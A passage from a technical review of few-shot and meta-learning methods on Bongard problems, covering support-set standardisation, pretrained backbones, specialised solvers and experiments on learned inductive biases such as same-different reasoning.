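ProtoNet may also have gained less because the benchmark selects queries far from their own class average, which hurts a prototype classifier more when its features are pretrained than when they are random. On Bongard-HOI, where the queries are random, ProtoNet rose 13 points with an OpenCLIP backbone. This suggests that better features can help it a lot, although the architecture changed as well as the weights.

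More pre-training data did not help every method, either. Meta-Baseline scored 56.5% with ImageNet-22K weights and 55.3% with OpenCLIP.

### The dispute over ordinary images

Researchers disagree about whether meta-training is needed at all for ordinary few-shot tasks. Hu and colleagues describe several studies that trained a conventional classifier on the base classes and then fitted a simple linear or nearest-average classifier to each new task. These baselines often did surprisingly well against sophisticated meta-learners, though Hu and colleagues say the question has no conclusive answer.

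Their own experiments separate the two kinds of training. They pre-trained with DINO, which teaches a network to make consistent predictions for large and small crops of an unlabelled image and, unlike MoCo, doesn't use negative examples. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50 and a nearest-average classifier. Meta-Dataset combines ten image collections. The other two columns are for five examples per class.

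| Training | Meta-Dataset | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training only | 62.9% | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| Pre-training only | 63.8% | 91.5% | 76.1% |
| Both | 72.4% | 92.0% | 84.0% |

Pre-training makes meta-training almost unnecessary on miniImageNet, but that benchmark's test classes also overlap most directly with the pre-training images. On the other two benchmarks, meta-training adds about eight points even after pre-training. A good backbone is important, as the simple baselines showed, but that doesn't mean meta-training is redundant.

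One possible defence of meta-learning is that it needs more varied tasks than the usual benchmarks provide. Hu and colleagues found some support for this with a small pretrained transformer, which averaged 68.4% on Meta-Dataset after meta-training on ImageNet alone and 78.4% after meta-training on eight of the ten collections. But those eight collections also supplied most of the test tasks, so the gain may come from familiarity as well as variety. Bongard-LOGO already has thousands of concepts that each appear in a single puzzle, and this variety could be another reason MoCo added so little there.

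A fair comparison also has to control for the data and architecture. A large backbone that has trained on the test classes will beat a small one that hasn't, whatever the merits of meta-learning. Hu and colleagues accept that overlap between training and test classes matters when comparing meta-learning algorithms. They recommend measuring how much each algorithm improves on a linear classifier or fine-tuning with the same backbone and external data. They also argue that overlapping images do not explain their strong results, because CLIP did about as well after training on different photographs. But those photographs probably contained the test classes too, so familiarity with the classes may still have helped.

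Pre-training can change how the heads rank, but not always in the direction seen on Bongard-OpenWorld. When Lee and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-FS, the prototype head (ProtoNet) and the SVM head (MetaOptNet) tied at about 72% with one example per class. When Hu and colleagues used a pretrained transformer, ProtoNet scored 81.1% and MetaOptNet only 70.2%. Hu and colleagues used the same training recipe for both, which may have suited MetaOptNet badly, but the result still counts against a general rule that more flexible heads gain more from pre-training.

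Some recent work combines the two approaches. *Learning to Learn with Contrastive Meta-Objective* (2024) builds a contrastive objective into meta-training. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses contrastive learning across several image domains, and notes that an earlier study of its use in both pre-training and meta-training covered only one domain. The 2026 fine-tuning studies mentioned earlier assume a pretrained backbone and compare ways of adapting it.

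For Bongard problems, the contrastive loss can also use the labels within each puzzle, so that drawings with the same concept count as matches rather than negatives. Raghuraman and colleagues trained a backbone with such a loss and reached 75.3% accuracy on Bongard-LOGO when they also adapted its features to the support set as a whole.

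## Repeating the comparison with support-set context added

Raghuraman and colleagues made two changes to the Bongard-LOGO comparison. One was the contrastive loss that uses each puzzle's labels. The other, adding support-set context, was simpler and nearly removed the differences between heads. They argue that researchers have underestimated neural networks on Bongard problems because many learners embed each image without regard to the rest of the puzzle, which lowers their accuracy.

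One example is a photograph puzzle about reading a laptop. Every support image contains a laptop, so a person solving it soon ignores the laptops and looks at what people are doing with them. An embedding computed from one photograph cannot reflect that the laptop is irrelevant, because this is apparent only from the other photographs.

### Standardising the support set

The remedy has no trained weights. For each feature j, take its mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j over the twelve support images, positive and negative together. Then rescale every embedding f, including the query's:

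$$\tilde f_j=\frac{f_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The query does not contribute to μ or σ. Raghuraman and colleagues note that this step is not new in few-shot learning but leading methods often leave it out.

Subtracting the mean removes whatever all the images share. This changes cosine similarities, which the prototype and nearest-neighbour heads use, but not squared distances. Suppose two embeddings are (10, 1) and (10, -1), where the first coordinate encodes the laptop. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost identical. If the mean is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), which point in opposite directions.

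Dividing each feature by its standard deviation within the puzzle, σ_j, reduces the influence of features that vary a lot. In a prototype classifier based on squared distance, the weight on feature j is proportional to d_j, the difference between its two class averages. After standardising, the weight is proportional to d_j/σ_j².

In the toy episode, convexity has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the six support examples, so standardising leaves it unchanged. Size has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.77, so the prototypes move from (1, 4) and (-1, 2) to (1, 0.36) and (-1, -0.36).

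| Query | After standardising | Squared distance to positive prototype | Squared distance to negative prototype | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), truly positive | (1, -0.72) | 1.17 | 4.13 | Positive (right) |
| (-1, 3), truly negative | (-1, 0) | 4.13 | 0.13 | Negative (right) |

The prototype classifier now classifies both queries and all six support examples correctly. Convexity has 7.7 times the weight of size, whereas before they had equal weight. Nearest-neighbour classification also improves. A non-convex query at (-1, 8) is closest to the convex example at (1, 8) on the raw embeddings, but to the non-convex example at (-1, 4) after standardising.

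However, standardising treats each feature separately, so it cannot help with a concept like "both figures have the same fill", where neither figure's fill is informative by itself. It can also magnify noise. If a feature barely varies among the support images, σ_j is tiny, and a query that differs in that feature gets a very large standardised value even if the feature is irrelevant.

It also does not remove the problem of many irrelevant features. Suppose one of 128 independent features identifies the concept perfectly and the other 127 are normally distributed noise. With six examples a side, a standardised prototype classifier would be right only about 60% of the time, because the chance differences in the noise features add up. Many of the backbone's features therefore still need to be relevant.

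### Training on the puzzle's own labels

For Bongard-LOGO, Raghuraman and colleagues trained the same ResNet-15 backbone as the original comparison, starting from random weights. For each pair of positives i and j in a puzzle, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(f_i,f_j)/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(f_i,f_j)/\tau)+\sum_{k\in\mathcal N}\exp(\cos(f_i,f_k)/\tau)}$$

where 𝒩 is the set of negatives in the same puzzle and τ is 0.1. If two positives have a cosine of 0.8 and each of six negatives has a cosine of 0.5 with the anchor, the match gets a probability of 77%.

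This loss has the same form as MoCo's, but the match is a different drawing of the same concept. It doesn't pull the negatives towards one another, which is sensible because they may have nothing in common.

Like MoCo's loss, it resembles metric-based meta-training. The backbone learns from the same puzzles as before, but without the heads used by any of the three families.

### Three heads on one kind of backbone

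Raghuraman and colleagues then applied three heads to the trained embeddings: prototypes, an SVM, and a majority vote among the nearest support examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after standardising.

| Head | Longer free-form shapes | New shape pairs | New attribute pairs | Held-out attribute | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 68.9 → 72.9 | 68.8 → 80.8 | 64.7 → 66.8 | 66.2 → 71.3 | 67.1 → 73.0 |
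| SVM | 65.7 → 72.2 | 75.3 → 83.8 | 65.4 → 68.3 | 70.4 → 71.8 | 69.2 → 74.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.1 → 73.0 | 69.3 → 84.9 | 62.8 → 67.8 | 63.3 → 71.0 | 64.4 → 74.2 |

The spread between the heads' averages shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.2, and nearest neighbours go from last place to first. The 1.2-point gap is about one standard error of the difference between two averages on this benchmark, so the three standardised heads are effectively tied.

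Standardising the features cuts the SVM's deficit against prototypes from 3.2 points to 0.7 on free-form shapes, the only split where ProtoNet clearly beat MetaOptNet. Much of that deficit therefore seems to come from how the features are scaled.

Every head improved on every split, but the gains were larger for free-form shapes and shape pairs than for abstract attributes. This is surprising if the main difficulty with abstract concepts is that the relevant feature changes from puzzle to puzzle. The reason may be that the backbone encodes shapes better than attributes, and rescaling cannot recover a feature that the embedding lacks.

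The new loss made less difference than one might expect. Without standardisation, prototypes averaged less than a point higher than the original ProtoNet, whereas the SVM scored 4.9 points higher than MetaOptNet. Training length was similar, at about 108 passes through the puzzles compared with 100, but other settings differed.

The same backbones did much worse on roughly 200 hand-made Bongard problems, including Bongard's own. Standardising raised accuracy from 57.5% to 57.8% for prototypes, from 60.1% to 61.3% for the SVM, and from 56.8% to 58.1% for nearest neighbours. The backbones had trained only on Bongard-LOGO, so their embeddings probably lacked many of the concepts in these problems.

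### A transformer that imitates an SVM

Standardising uses the same formula in every puzzle. Raghuraman and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer to learn from thousands of puzzles how to turn a support set into a classifier. The transformer takes as input the standardised support embeddings and a "task" token. Each embedding has a trained vector added to mark it as positive or negative, and the output for the task token becomes the classifier.

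In *SVM-Mimic*, the transformer imitates an SVM that has more information than it does:

1. An ordinary SVM fits a boundary to all the support images of a training puzzle and to its two queries, with their true labels.
2. The transformer receives a random subset of the support images, with at least two from each side.
3. The transformer outputs a boundary, and the loss is one minus the cosine between its coefficients and the SVM's.

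The transformer has to predict the boundary that the missing images would have produced, so it can learn what tends to be true across puzzles. For photographs, training also sometimes flips one positive and one negative label so that the transformer learns to handle labelling errors. *Prototype-Mimic* is similar but has two task tokens and predicts the two prototypes.

SVM-Mimic averaged 75.3% on Bongard-LOGO, 1.3 points more than the standardised SVM, and Prototype-Mimic averaged 73.6%, 0.6 points more than standardised prototypes. SVM-Mimic's gain was larger on the held-out attribute, at 2.4 points, but still within the noise. The transformer didn't help on the hand-made problems, where SVM-Mimic scored 60.8%. Raghuraman and colleagues attribute this to the change in the type of puzzle, since the transformer had trained only on Bongard-LOGO.

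SVM-Mimic is hard to assign to a single family. It is memory-based in that a network takes the labelled examples as input and keeps its weights fixed during the episode. But its training targets come from an optimisation-based learner, and its backbone learns from a loss much like those of metric-based learners.

### Photographs with pretrained features

On Bongard-HOI, Raghuraman and colleagues used pretrained encoders. When the encoder was frozen, the simple heads needed no training on the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four test splits.

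| Head | Frozen CLIP | Frozen DINO | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 68.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Prototypes, standardised | 71.1 | 73.9 | 75.8 |
| SVM | 69.6 | 73.3 | – |
| SVM, standardised | 71.0 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4 | 68.3 | – |
| Nearest neighbours, standardised | 69.4 | 71.8 | – |
| Prototype-Mimic | 71.9 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SVM-Mimic | 72.5 | 74.1 | 76.4 |

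Plain prototypes on frozen CLIP features beat the best meta-learners in the original Bongard-HOI comparison by more than ten points, even though those meta-learners had trained on the puzzles. The most likely reason is CLIP's pretraining on captions, which often describe what people are doing. The last column uses Hu and colleagues' pipeline, which fine-tunes the encoder so that its prototypes classify better.

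As before, standardising brings the heads closer together. The spread falls from 6.1 points to 1.7 with CLIP and from 5.0 to 2.1 with DINO. Standardising helps the SVM least with DINO, by 0.2 points.

The transformer helps less when the features are stronger. Prototype-Mimic does better than standardised prototypes with frozen CLIP, but worse with DINO and fine-tuned CLIP. Raghuraman and colleagues suggest that the transformer mainly compensates for errors and ambiguities in the embeddings, so there is less to correct when the embeddings are good.

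### How much of the gain is context?

Standardising may help simply because pretrained features have awkward offsets and scales, regardless of the puzzle. Raghuraman and colleagues tested this with frozen CLIP features by computing the mean and standard deviation over the whole training set instead of the support set.

| Head | No standardising | Training-set statistics | Support-set statistics |
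|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 68.9% | 70.1% | 71.1% |
| SVM | 69.6% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 65.9% | 69.4% |

The SVM did just as well with whole-dataset statistics as with support-set context, so none of its gain is evidence that context helps. Whole-dataset statistics also account for about half the gain for prototypes, leaving about one point, and two-fifths of the gain for nearest neighbours, leaving about 3.5 points.

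This pattern makes sense because an SVM already uses the support set to weight features, while a nearest-neighbour head cannot. The paper's title, *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, is therefore accurate for some heads but too strong for others, at least on photographs. The gains were larger on Bongard-LOGO, but the paper has no equivalent test there, so it is unclear how much of them came from context.

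SNAIL and WReN-Bongard both process the support examples together, yet both did badly on Bongard-LOGO, so access to the context is also not enough. A network that could learn to rescale its features may fail to do so, whereas standardising rescales them in every episode.

### Specialised solvers

Some researchers have designed whole architectures for puzzles of this kind. Yang, You and colleagues (2023) introduced *PredRNet*, originally for Raven's matrices, in *Neural Prediction Errors enable Analogical Visual Reasoning in Human Standard Intelligence Tests*. PredRNet's encoder embeds each image separately. A "predictive reasoning block" then predicts the answer's features from those of the context images, and subtracts this prediction from the features of a candidate answer. The difference, called the prediction error, passes to the next block with the context features, so the network can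 revise its prediction several times before it scores the candidate. In a Bongard problem, the queries replace the candidate answers.

PredRNet averages 72.3% on Bongard-LOGO. Raghuraman and colleagues considered it difficult to extend to photographs because it trains its encoder from scratch. Yang, Xie and colleagues have since tested it on natural images, including Bongard-HOI, and added a self-supervised version (*Neural Prediction Errors as a Unified Cue for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, 2025).

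The highest scores come from a series of solvers with larger backbones. Song and Yuan based *Triple-CFN* on the idea that how a drawing should be described depends on the concept. A ResNet-18 produces a "concept" vector from each image, a ResNet-50 produces "features", and an attention layer uses the concept to select among the features. A penalty on correlated features discourages the network from keeping only the information needed for the training puzzles. Some versions also alternate between updating the two networks.

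Song and Yuan (2024) argue in *D4C* that a solver learns whatever separates the positives from the given negatives, which may be much looser than the intended concept. They add a second network that generates embeddings of more deceptive negatives, which the solver must learn to reject. They combine this network with several solvers, including *Lico-Net-Bongard*, which represents each image by probability distributions instead of single points. Song and Yuan's (2024) *Valen*, from *Supplementary Results for Funny-Valen-Tine*, treats the six positives as a Raven-style question and all the other images as possible answers. An add-on called Tine generates harder negatives for it.

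| Solver | Longer free-form shapes | New shape pairs | New attribute pairs | Held-out attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-Mimic | 73.3 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| PredRNet | 74.6 | 75.2 | 71.1 | 68.4 |
| Plain ResNet-18 | 88.1 | 97.9 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Triple-CFN, alternating updates | 92.6 | 98.5 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Triple-CFN with D4C | 92.8 | 98.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| Valen with Tine | 92.4 | 98.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
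| *With flipped and rotated training drawings* | | | | |
| Triple-CFN, alternating updates | 94.3 | 99.8 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| Lico-Net-Bongard with D4C | 95.0 | 99.6 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| Valen with Tine | 95.2 | 99.6 | 84.6 | 82.9 |

These solvers have almost solved the new shape pairs. The abstract splits are harder, and without extra training drawings the elaborate designs beat a plain ResNet-18 by only two or three points. Adding flipped and rotated drawings raises the best scores to about 84%. People who skimmed the instructions scored 71%, and those who studied them scored 91%. The improvement supports the reviewer who suspected that the original methods did worse because they lacked built-in rotation invariance.

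Some caution is necessary with these tables. They have no figures for variation between training runs. They also list MetaOptNet at 65.9% and 67.5% on the two abstract splits, where Nie and colleagues' results are 61.7% and 63.3%. With the higher figures, MetaOptNet would have led the original meta-learners on both. (The prose of Song and Yuan also lists the held-out attribute before the new attribute pairs, but the columns of their tables are in the usual order.)

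These results also weaken the case for adding context. The plain ResNet-18 and Triple-CFN embed each drawing separately, yet both beat SVM-Mimic on every split. Valen, which processes the positives together, does no better than Triple-CFN on abstract shapes. A good enough backbone can apparently make up for missing context. Raghuraman and colleagues suggest that standardising might improve these solvers too, but nobody seems to have tried it.

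It is unclear why the ResNet-18 does so much better than the ResNet-15, since the two losses are nearly the same. Song and Yuan used a larger backbone than Raghuraman and colleagues, and a temperature of 0.001 instead of 0.1. At 0.001, a cosine advantage of 0.01 makes the match 22,000 times as likely as a negative. The backbone then only has to rank the drawings correctly, without separating them widely, which may make it easier for one embedding to satisfy thousands of conflicting puzzles.

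### Rankings as evidence of inductive bias

In the original comparison, ProtoNet led MetaOptNet by about two points and SNAIL by about seven. Standardising changed the average scores of three simple heads by five to ten points without adding any trained weights. Because the ranking changes this much with preprocessing, it is weak evidence about the meta-learning families.

The heads have different inductive biases. Nearest neighbours, for instance, is very sensitive to feature scaling. But this sensitivity is a much narrower property than being good or bad at abstract concepts, and it largely disappears once the features are on a common scale.

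The variation within a family supports the same conclusion. WReN-Bongard and PredRNet both come from work on Raven's matrices, and both count as memory-based here because they feed the labelled examples into a network whose weights stay fixed. Their averages differ by 20 points, far more than the gap between the best methods of any two families in the original table.

However, Raghuraman and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment with standardising added. They attached the heads to backbones already trained with a separate loss, whereas ProtoNet, MetaOptNet and ANIL train the backbone through the head. This difference could matter a great deal, because in Ren and colleagues' attribute experiments, logistic regression beat prototypes on fixed embeddings but lost its advantage when the head was part of meta-training. Adding a standardising step between the backbone and each head,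 then meta-training all the methods again, would show whether the families still differ.

So far, the choice of head has mattered little for abstract concepts. The three standardised heads are within 1.5 points of one another on new attribute pairs and within 0.8 on the held-out attribute. The plain ResNet-18, which only compares cosine similarities, beats the best of them by 7.7 and 4.0 points.

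## Experiments that isolate meta-learning as a source of bias

Methods differ in how easily they train and which settings suit them, as well as in their inductive biases, so even a reliable lead on a benchmark would not show that a method's bias was responsible. An experiment can get closer to the cause by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with episodes in which each class could be defined by shape or by colour. If the correct labels for the queries follow shape, meta-training should bias the network towards shape. If the labels follow colour instead, the same network should learn a bias towards colour from the same images, and the difference would have to come from the tasks.

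### Same or different?

Gupta and colleagues changed the training procedure. Their networks had to classify the two shapes in an image as the same or different, which cannot be determined from either shape alone.

Gupta and colleagues used ten tasks, each with its own type of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. One task came from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 visual puzzles, and the other nine came from an earlier study by Puebla and Bowers. For meta-training with MAML, they generated 1,000 episodes per task, each with four to ten labelled support images and three queries. For ordinary training, they pooled the images from all these episodes, so both procedures used the same labelled data.

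The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers. With ordinary training, average accuracy on new images was almost exactly 50% (chance) at every depth, but the two-layer network reached 99% on "scrambled" shapes and 80% on "lines". Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because only these two types consist entirely of straight lines and right angles, which shallow networks can detect.

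With MAML, the two-layer network was still at chance on most tasks, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten. Gupta and colleagues then left out one type of shape at a time and tested the six-layer network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven types and lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were the hardest, but the network beat chance on them, unlike two much larger pretrained ResNets in Puebla and Bowers's study.

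Their explanation is that ordinary training rewards a network for doing better on the examples it has just processed, while MAML rewards it for learning from some images in a way that helps with others. A feature that encodes sameness will help with the next image, but the angle of a particular corner rarely will.

### Labelled examples at test time

The meta-learner and the ordinary network trained on the same images, but only the meta-learner received labelled examples at test time. It could take a gradient step on this support set before classifying the queries.

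This probably matters little for familiar shapes, because the ordinary network had already trained on roughly 10,000 labelled images of each type and another ten would add almost no information. Ten labelled images could matter more for a new type of shape. Gupta and colleagues didn't test their ordinary networks on held-out types, so that comparison relies on the earlier ResNets, which differ in architecture and training data.

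A simple control would be to skip the gradient step at test time, but Gupta and colleagues don't report this. "Same" means the same thing in all ten tasks, so the network doesn't need a support set to learn the concept. If it still scored about 95% on new shapes, the extra labels could not explain its success. They describe MAML's role here as closer to a training algorithm than a way to find starting weights, which suggests that the network would pass this test. It would also be useful to give the ordinary network a support set and a gradient step, but they don't report this either.

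The learning rates also differed. Ordinary training used 0.001, while MAML used 0.0001 for its outer steps and 0.01 for its inner steps. The experiment therefore shows that MAML succeeded where one setup for ordinary training failed, but a different setup might have worked.

### Ordinary training can succeed

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, showed that even a plain network with one hidden layer can learn the relation. They gave it pairs of random vectors and tested it on vectors it had never encountered. Let u and v be the sums of the entries in the two vectors. Four hidden units are enough to compute

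$$f=|u+v|-\rho\,|u-v|$$

where ρ is a positive weight and the network answers "same" if f is positive. For identical vectors, the second term vanishes and f is 2|u|, so the answer is right. For two independent random vectors, the answer is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is about 94% when ρ is 10.

Whether training finds a solution like this depends on what they call *learning richness*, meaning how much the network's internal representations change during training. The scale of the output and the learning rate control it. For a rich network trained on pairs drawn from L different vectors, they estimate the accuracy on new vectors as

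$$\frac12+\frac12\,\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(L^2-L)}{13(\pi-2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 91% for three training vectors and 97.5% for five, whatever their length. A "lazy" network, whose representations barely change, may need a number of training vectors that grows with the square of their length.

Rich networks also learned to compare bit patterns and pentominoes (shapes made of five squares) in images. An earlier team's network had stayed at chance on pentominoes without a special training curriculum. But the shapes in these images always sat in the cells of a fixed grid, which probably makes them easier to compare than shapes that can appear anywhere. On photographs, however, where "same" meant in the same class, the richest network did worst.

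Depth is another possible factor, though it is not always enough. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNets can exceed 99% on the original same-different task, while AlexNet, a shallower network, stays at chance. But when Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on 6,400 images of similar shapes, it scored no better than chance. With CLIP pretraining, the same architecture scored 97.7%.

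### Generalising without meta-training

Tartaglini and colleagues also tested whether pretrained networks could apply the relation to new kinds of object. They fine-tuned a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer on one kind, froze its weights and tested it on all four kinds without giving it any labelled examples at test time. The table gives median accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects | Average on the other three |
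|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 72.6 |

The squiggle-trained network generalised this relation without meta-training, although one of its five runs did much worse than the rest. Transformers fine-tuned on these flat images also scored 80% to 90% on realistic 3D scenes, where two copies of an object could be rotated differently.

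The other rows show how much the choice of training images matters. Squiggles have no colour or texture, so the network has to compare their outlines. Coloured shapes let it rely on colour and texture instead. After fine-tuning on these shapes, the transformer called two objects "same" 89% of the time when their colour and texture matched but their shapes differed. After fine-tuning on grey versions without texture, it did so only 2% of the time. The architecture and pretraining were identical, so the fine-tuning images must have caused this difference in bias.

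Pretraining matters too. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and some of the captions may have contained phrases like "two of". Gupta and colleagues' networks were trained on about 100,000 images, without pretraining. The two results are compatible, since meta-training can help a small network learn the relation even if a large pretrained network doesn't need meta-training.

In both experiments, the relation is always same-different and only the objects change, so the learner does not have to work out which concept applies. In a Bongard problem, the learner has to determine from the support set whether sameness, convexity or something else separates the two sides.

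### How much does architecture matter?

Bencomo and colleagues asked whether good starting weights could make up for an unsuitable architecture. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. They used Meta-SGD, an extension of MAML that also learns a separate step size for each weight:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\odot\nabla L_S(\theta)$$

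Here α is a list of step sizes, one per weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A step size can be negative, so meta-training can change the direction of the update as well as its length.

The experiment covered 16 combinations of depth and width for each type of architecture. The combination that did best on validation tasks was trained further, and this procedure was repeated ten times. The meta-trained models then took one gradient step on each new task, while the same architectures starting from random weights took up to 200.

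One set of tasks resembles Bongard problems in that the concept changes from episode to episode. The images show 16 objects that vary in colour, shape, size and pattern, and each concept is a logical rule about these features. Another set uses handwritten characters, with 20 classes and five examples of each. The table gives accuracy in percent. The logical-concept scores are for five labelled examples in total, and the random-weight scores were measured after 200 steps.

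| Architecture | Logical concepts, random weights | Logical concepts, meta-trained | Characters, random weights | Characters, meta-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 63.5 | 82.3 | 28.5 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional | 71.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 94.9 |
| LSTM | 71.5 | 84.9 | 8.3 | 26.0 |
| Transformer | 71.6 | 85.8 | 11.9 | 89.6 |

On logical concepts, meta-training reduces the gap between the best and worst architectures from 8.2 points to 3.5. With 15 labelled examples, the gap falls from 2.8 points to 0.9. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that meta-training can greatly reduce or even eliminate differences between architectures.

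Part of this narrowing occurs because higher scores leave less room for differences. With 15 examples, the worst architecture makes about 1.25 times as many errors as the best, both with random weights and after meta-training. With ten examples, meta-training reduces this ratio from 1.42 to 1.20. Meta-training therefore reduces the absolute effect of architecture, but not always its relative effect.

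On characters, the differences between architectures remained large after meta-training. The transformer improved from 11.9% to 89.6%, but the LSTM reached only 26.0%, and the gap between the best and worst architectures widened slightly, from 65.3 to 68.9 points. Architecture also affected accuracy when training was less varied. When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained only on ancient alphabets, the convolutional network still scored 89.8% on the test alphabets, but the transformer dropped to 55.4%, below the fully connected network's 60.1%.

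### When a learned bias misleads

In Bencomo and colleagues' third set of tasks, modular arithmetic, the network had to infer a function such as "the remainder after dividing by 7" from noisy examples. After meta-training on odd divisors up to 40, all the architectures did fairly well on even divisors in the same range. With 20 examples, their mean squared errors were between 0.9 and 2.5, far below those of networks that started from random weights.

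The result was very different when they meta-trained on divisors up to 20 and tested on 21 to 40. Every architecture had a mean squared error above 50, where always guessing the average remainder would give roughly 80. The LSTM, which did best on familiar divisors, did worst on the new ones. In the examples Bencomo and colleagues plotted, it kept producing curves that resembled those from training, even though they clearly did not fit the new data.

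With 100 examples, meta-trained networks did worse than networks with random starting weights. After one gradient step, their errors were 52 to 113, compared with 38 to 51 without meta-training. A strong bias towards the training tasks helps when new tasks resemble them but can hurt otherwise. Meta-training could also hurt on a Bongard concept unlike any in training, although extrapolating to larger numbers is only loosely analogous to that.

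### Rules and matched statistics

Another approach keeps the learner fixed and changes the tasks. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) used a game in which a 7 × 7 board hides red tiles among blue ones. The player starts with one red tile showing and has to find the rest while uncovering as few blue tiles as possible. Simple rules generated the red patterns, which were chains, trees or loops.

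A learner might do well by discovering these rules or by relying on statistical regularities they produce, such as red tiles tending to be adjacent. To separate the two, Kumar and colleagues made control boards with similar statistics without using the rules. They trained a small network to predict a hidden tile from the other 48. Then they took a random board, hid one tile at a time and redrew its colour from the network's predicted probabilities, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards closely matched the originals in the number of red tiles and in how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour.

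The learner was an LSTM trained by reinforcement learning on a million boards. It was memory-based, since its weights stayed fixed during a game. Kumar and colleagues trained separate agents on the two types of board. They also tested 50 untrained people, half on each type.

People did better on the rule-based boards than on the control boards, and the agents showed the opposite pattern. At first, people beat the agents on both kinds of board, so the agents could have been weaker players in general. But when Kumar and colleagues added a convolutional layer, which makes it easier to use the positions of neighbouring tiles, the agents beat people on the control boards and still lost on the rule-based ones.

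The useful quantity here is a difference of differences:

$$(\text{people}_{\text{rule}}-\text{people}_{\text{control}})-(\text{agents}_{\text{rule}}-\text{agents}_{\text{control}})$$

Each term is an average score. Any fixed advantage that people have over agents cancels, as does any fixed difference in difficulty between the two types of board. A remaining difference is evidence that different boards are easy for people and for agents.

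On rule-based boards, people chose red tiles more often in the second half of a game, as one would expect if they had worked out the pattern, while the agents' success rate fell. Kumar and colleagues call a meta-learner's preference for learning some biases over others its "meta-inductive bias".

In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) extended the test to eight rules, 800 people and four architectures, including a transformer. Overall, people again did better on the rule-based boards, and all four architectures did better on the controls. But the LSTM did better on the rule-based boards for rectangles and crosses, and people showed no clear difference for symmetry. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that these agents cannot learn any abstract rule.

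However, a neural network generated the control boards, so they may contain mostly patterns that neural networks learn easily. The statistical checks also covered only the number of red tiles and groups of two or three neighbours, whereas symmetry can relate tiles that are far apart. These objections don't undermine the finding that people and agents differ, but they weaken the claim that agents prefer statistics to rules, because the control boards could be easier for networks for other reasons.

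### Adding descriptions and programs

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) then tried to change the agents' bias. They built smaller, 4 × 4 boards from people's expectations. Each participant guessed the colour of one hidden tile on a board supposedly made by a very simple rule, then passed the board to the next person. A neural network again generated the control boards.

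Agents trained only on the human-generated boards still did better on the controls. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls this "quite astonishing" because one would expect agents to do best on the kind of task they were trained on.

Kumar and colleagues next trained each agent to predict a vector that represented the hidden board, as well as to choose tiles. They changed only the source of the vector and kept the architecture, game and training boards the same.

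| Source of the additional target | Boards on which agents did better |
|---|---|
| None | Control |
| The board itself | No clear difference |
| Automatically generated lists of red tiles | Control |
| Programs made of basic drawing commands | No clear difference |
| Descriptions written by people | Human-generated |
| Programs that could reuse learned parts | Human-generated |

The lists specify every red tile, so the agents did not lack information about the board. The targets that did produce the human pattern used higher-level concepts. People wrote phrases like "U shape", and the program-writing system, DreamCoder, added frequently used sequences of commands to a library. Both made the descriptions shorter.

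The written descriptions could also have helped by bringing in outside knowledge, since a language model pretrained on a large amount of text converted them into vectors. But the programs with reusable parts had a similar effect without any text, so abstraction is the more likely explanation, at least on these very small boards.

Human descriptions raised the agents' performance on human-generated boards and lowered it on the controls, as one would expect if they changed the agents' bias rather than improving their general skill. Such a bias could be useful for Bongard problems, where people choose the concepts. Program-synthesis pre-training with only stroke-level commands helped on Bongard-LOGO, so programs with reusable parts would be a natural next test.

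### One family at a time

These experiments provide better evidence about causes than the Bongard benchmarks do, but they don't show how the three families rank. Gupta and colleagues and Bencomo and colleagues used only optimisation-based learners. These included Bencomo and colleagues' LSTMs and transformers, which processed each image as a sequence of patches and learned from the support set by gradient descent. The agents in the tile game were memory-based, and none of these studies meta-trained a metric-based learner.

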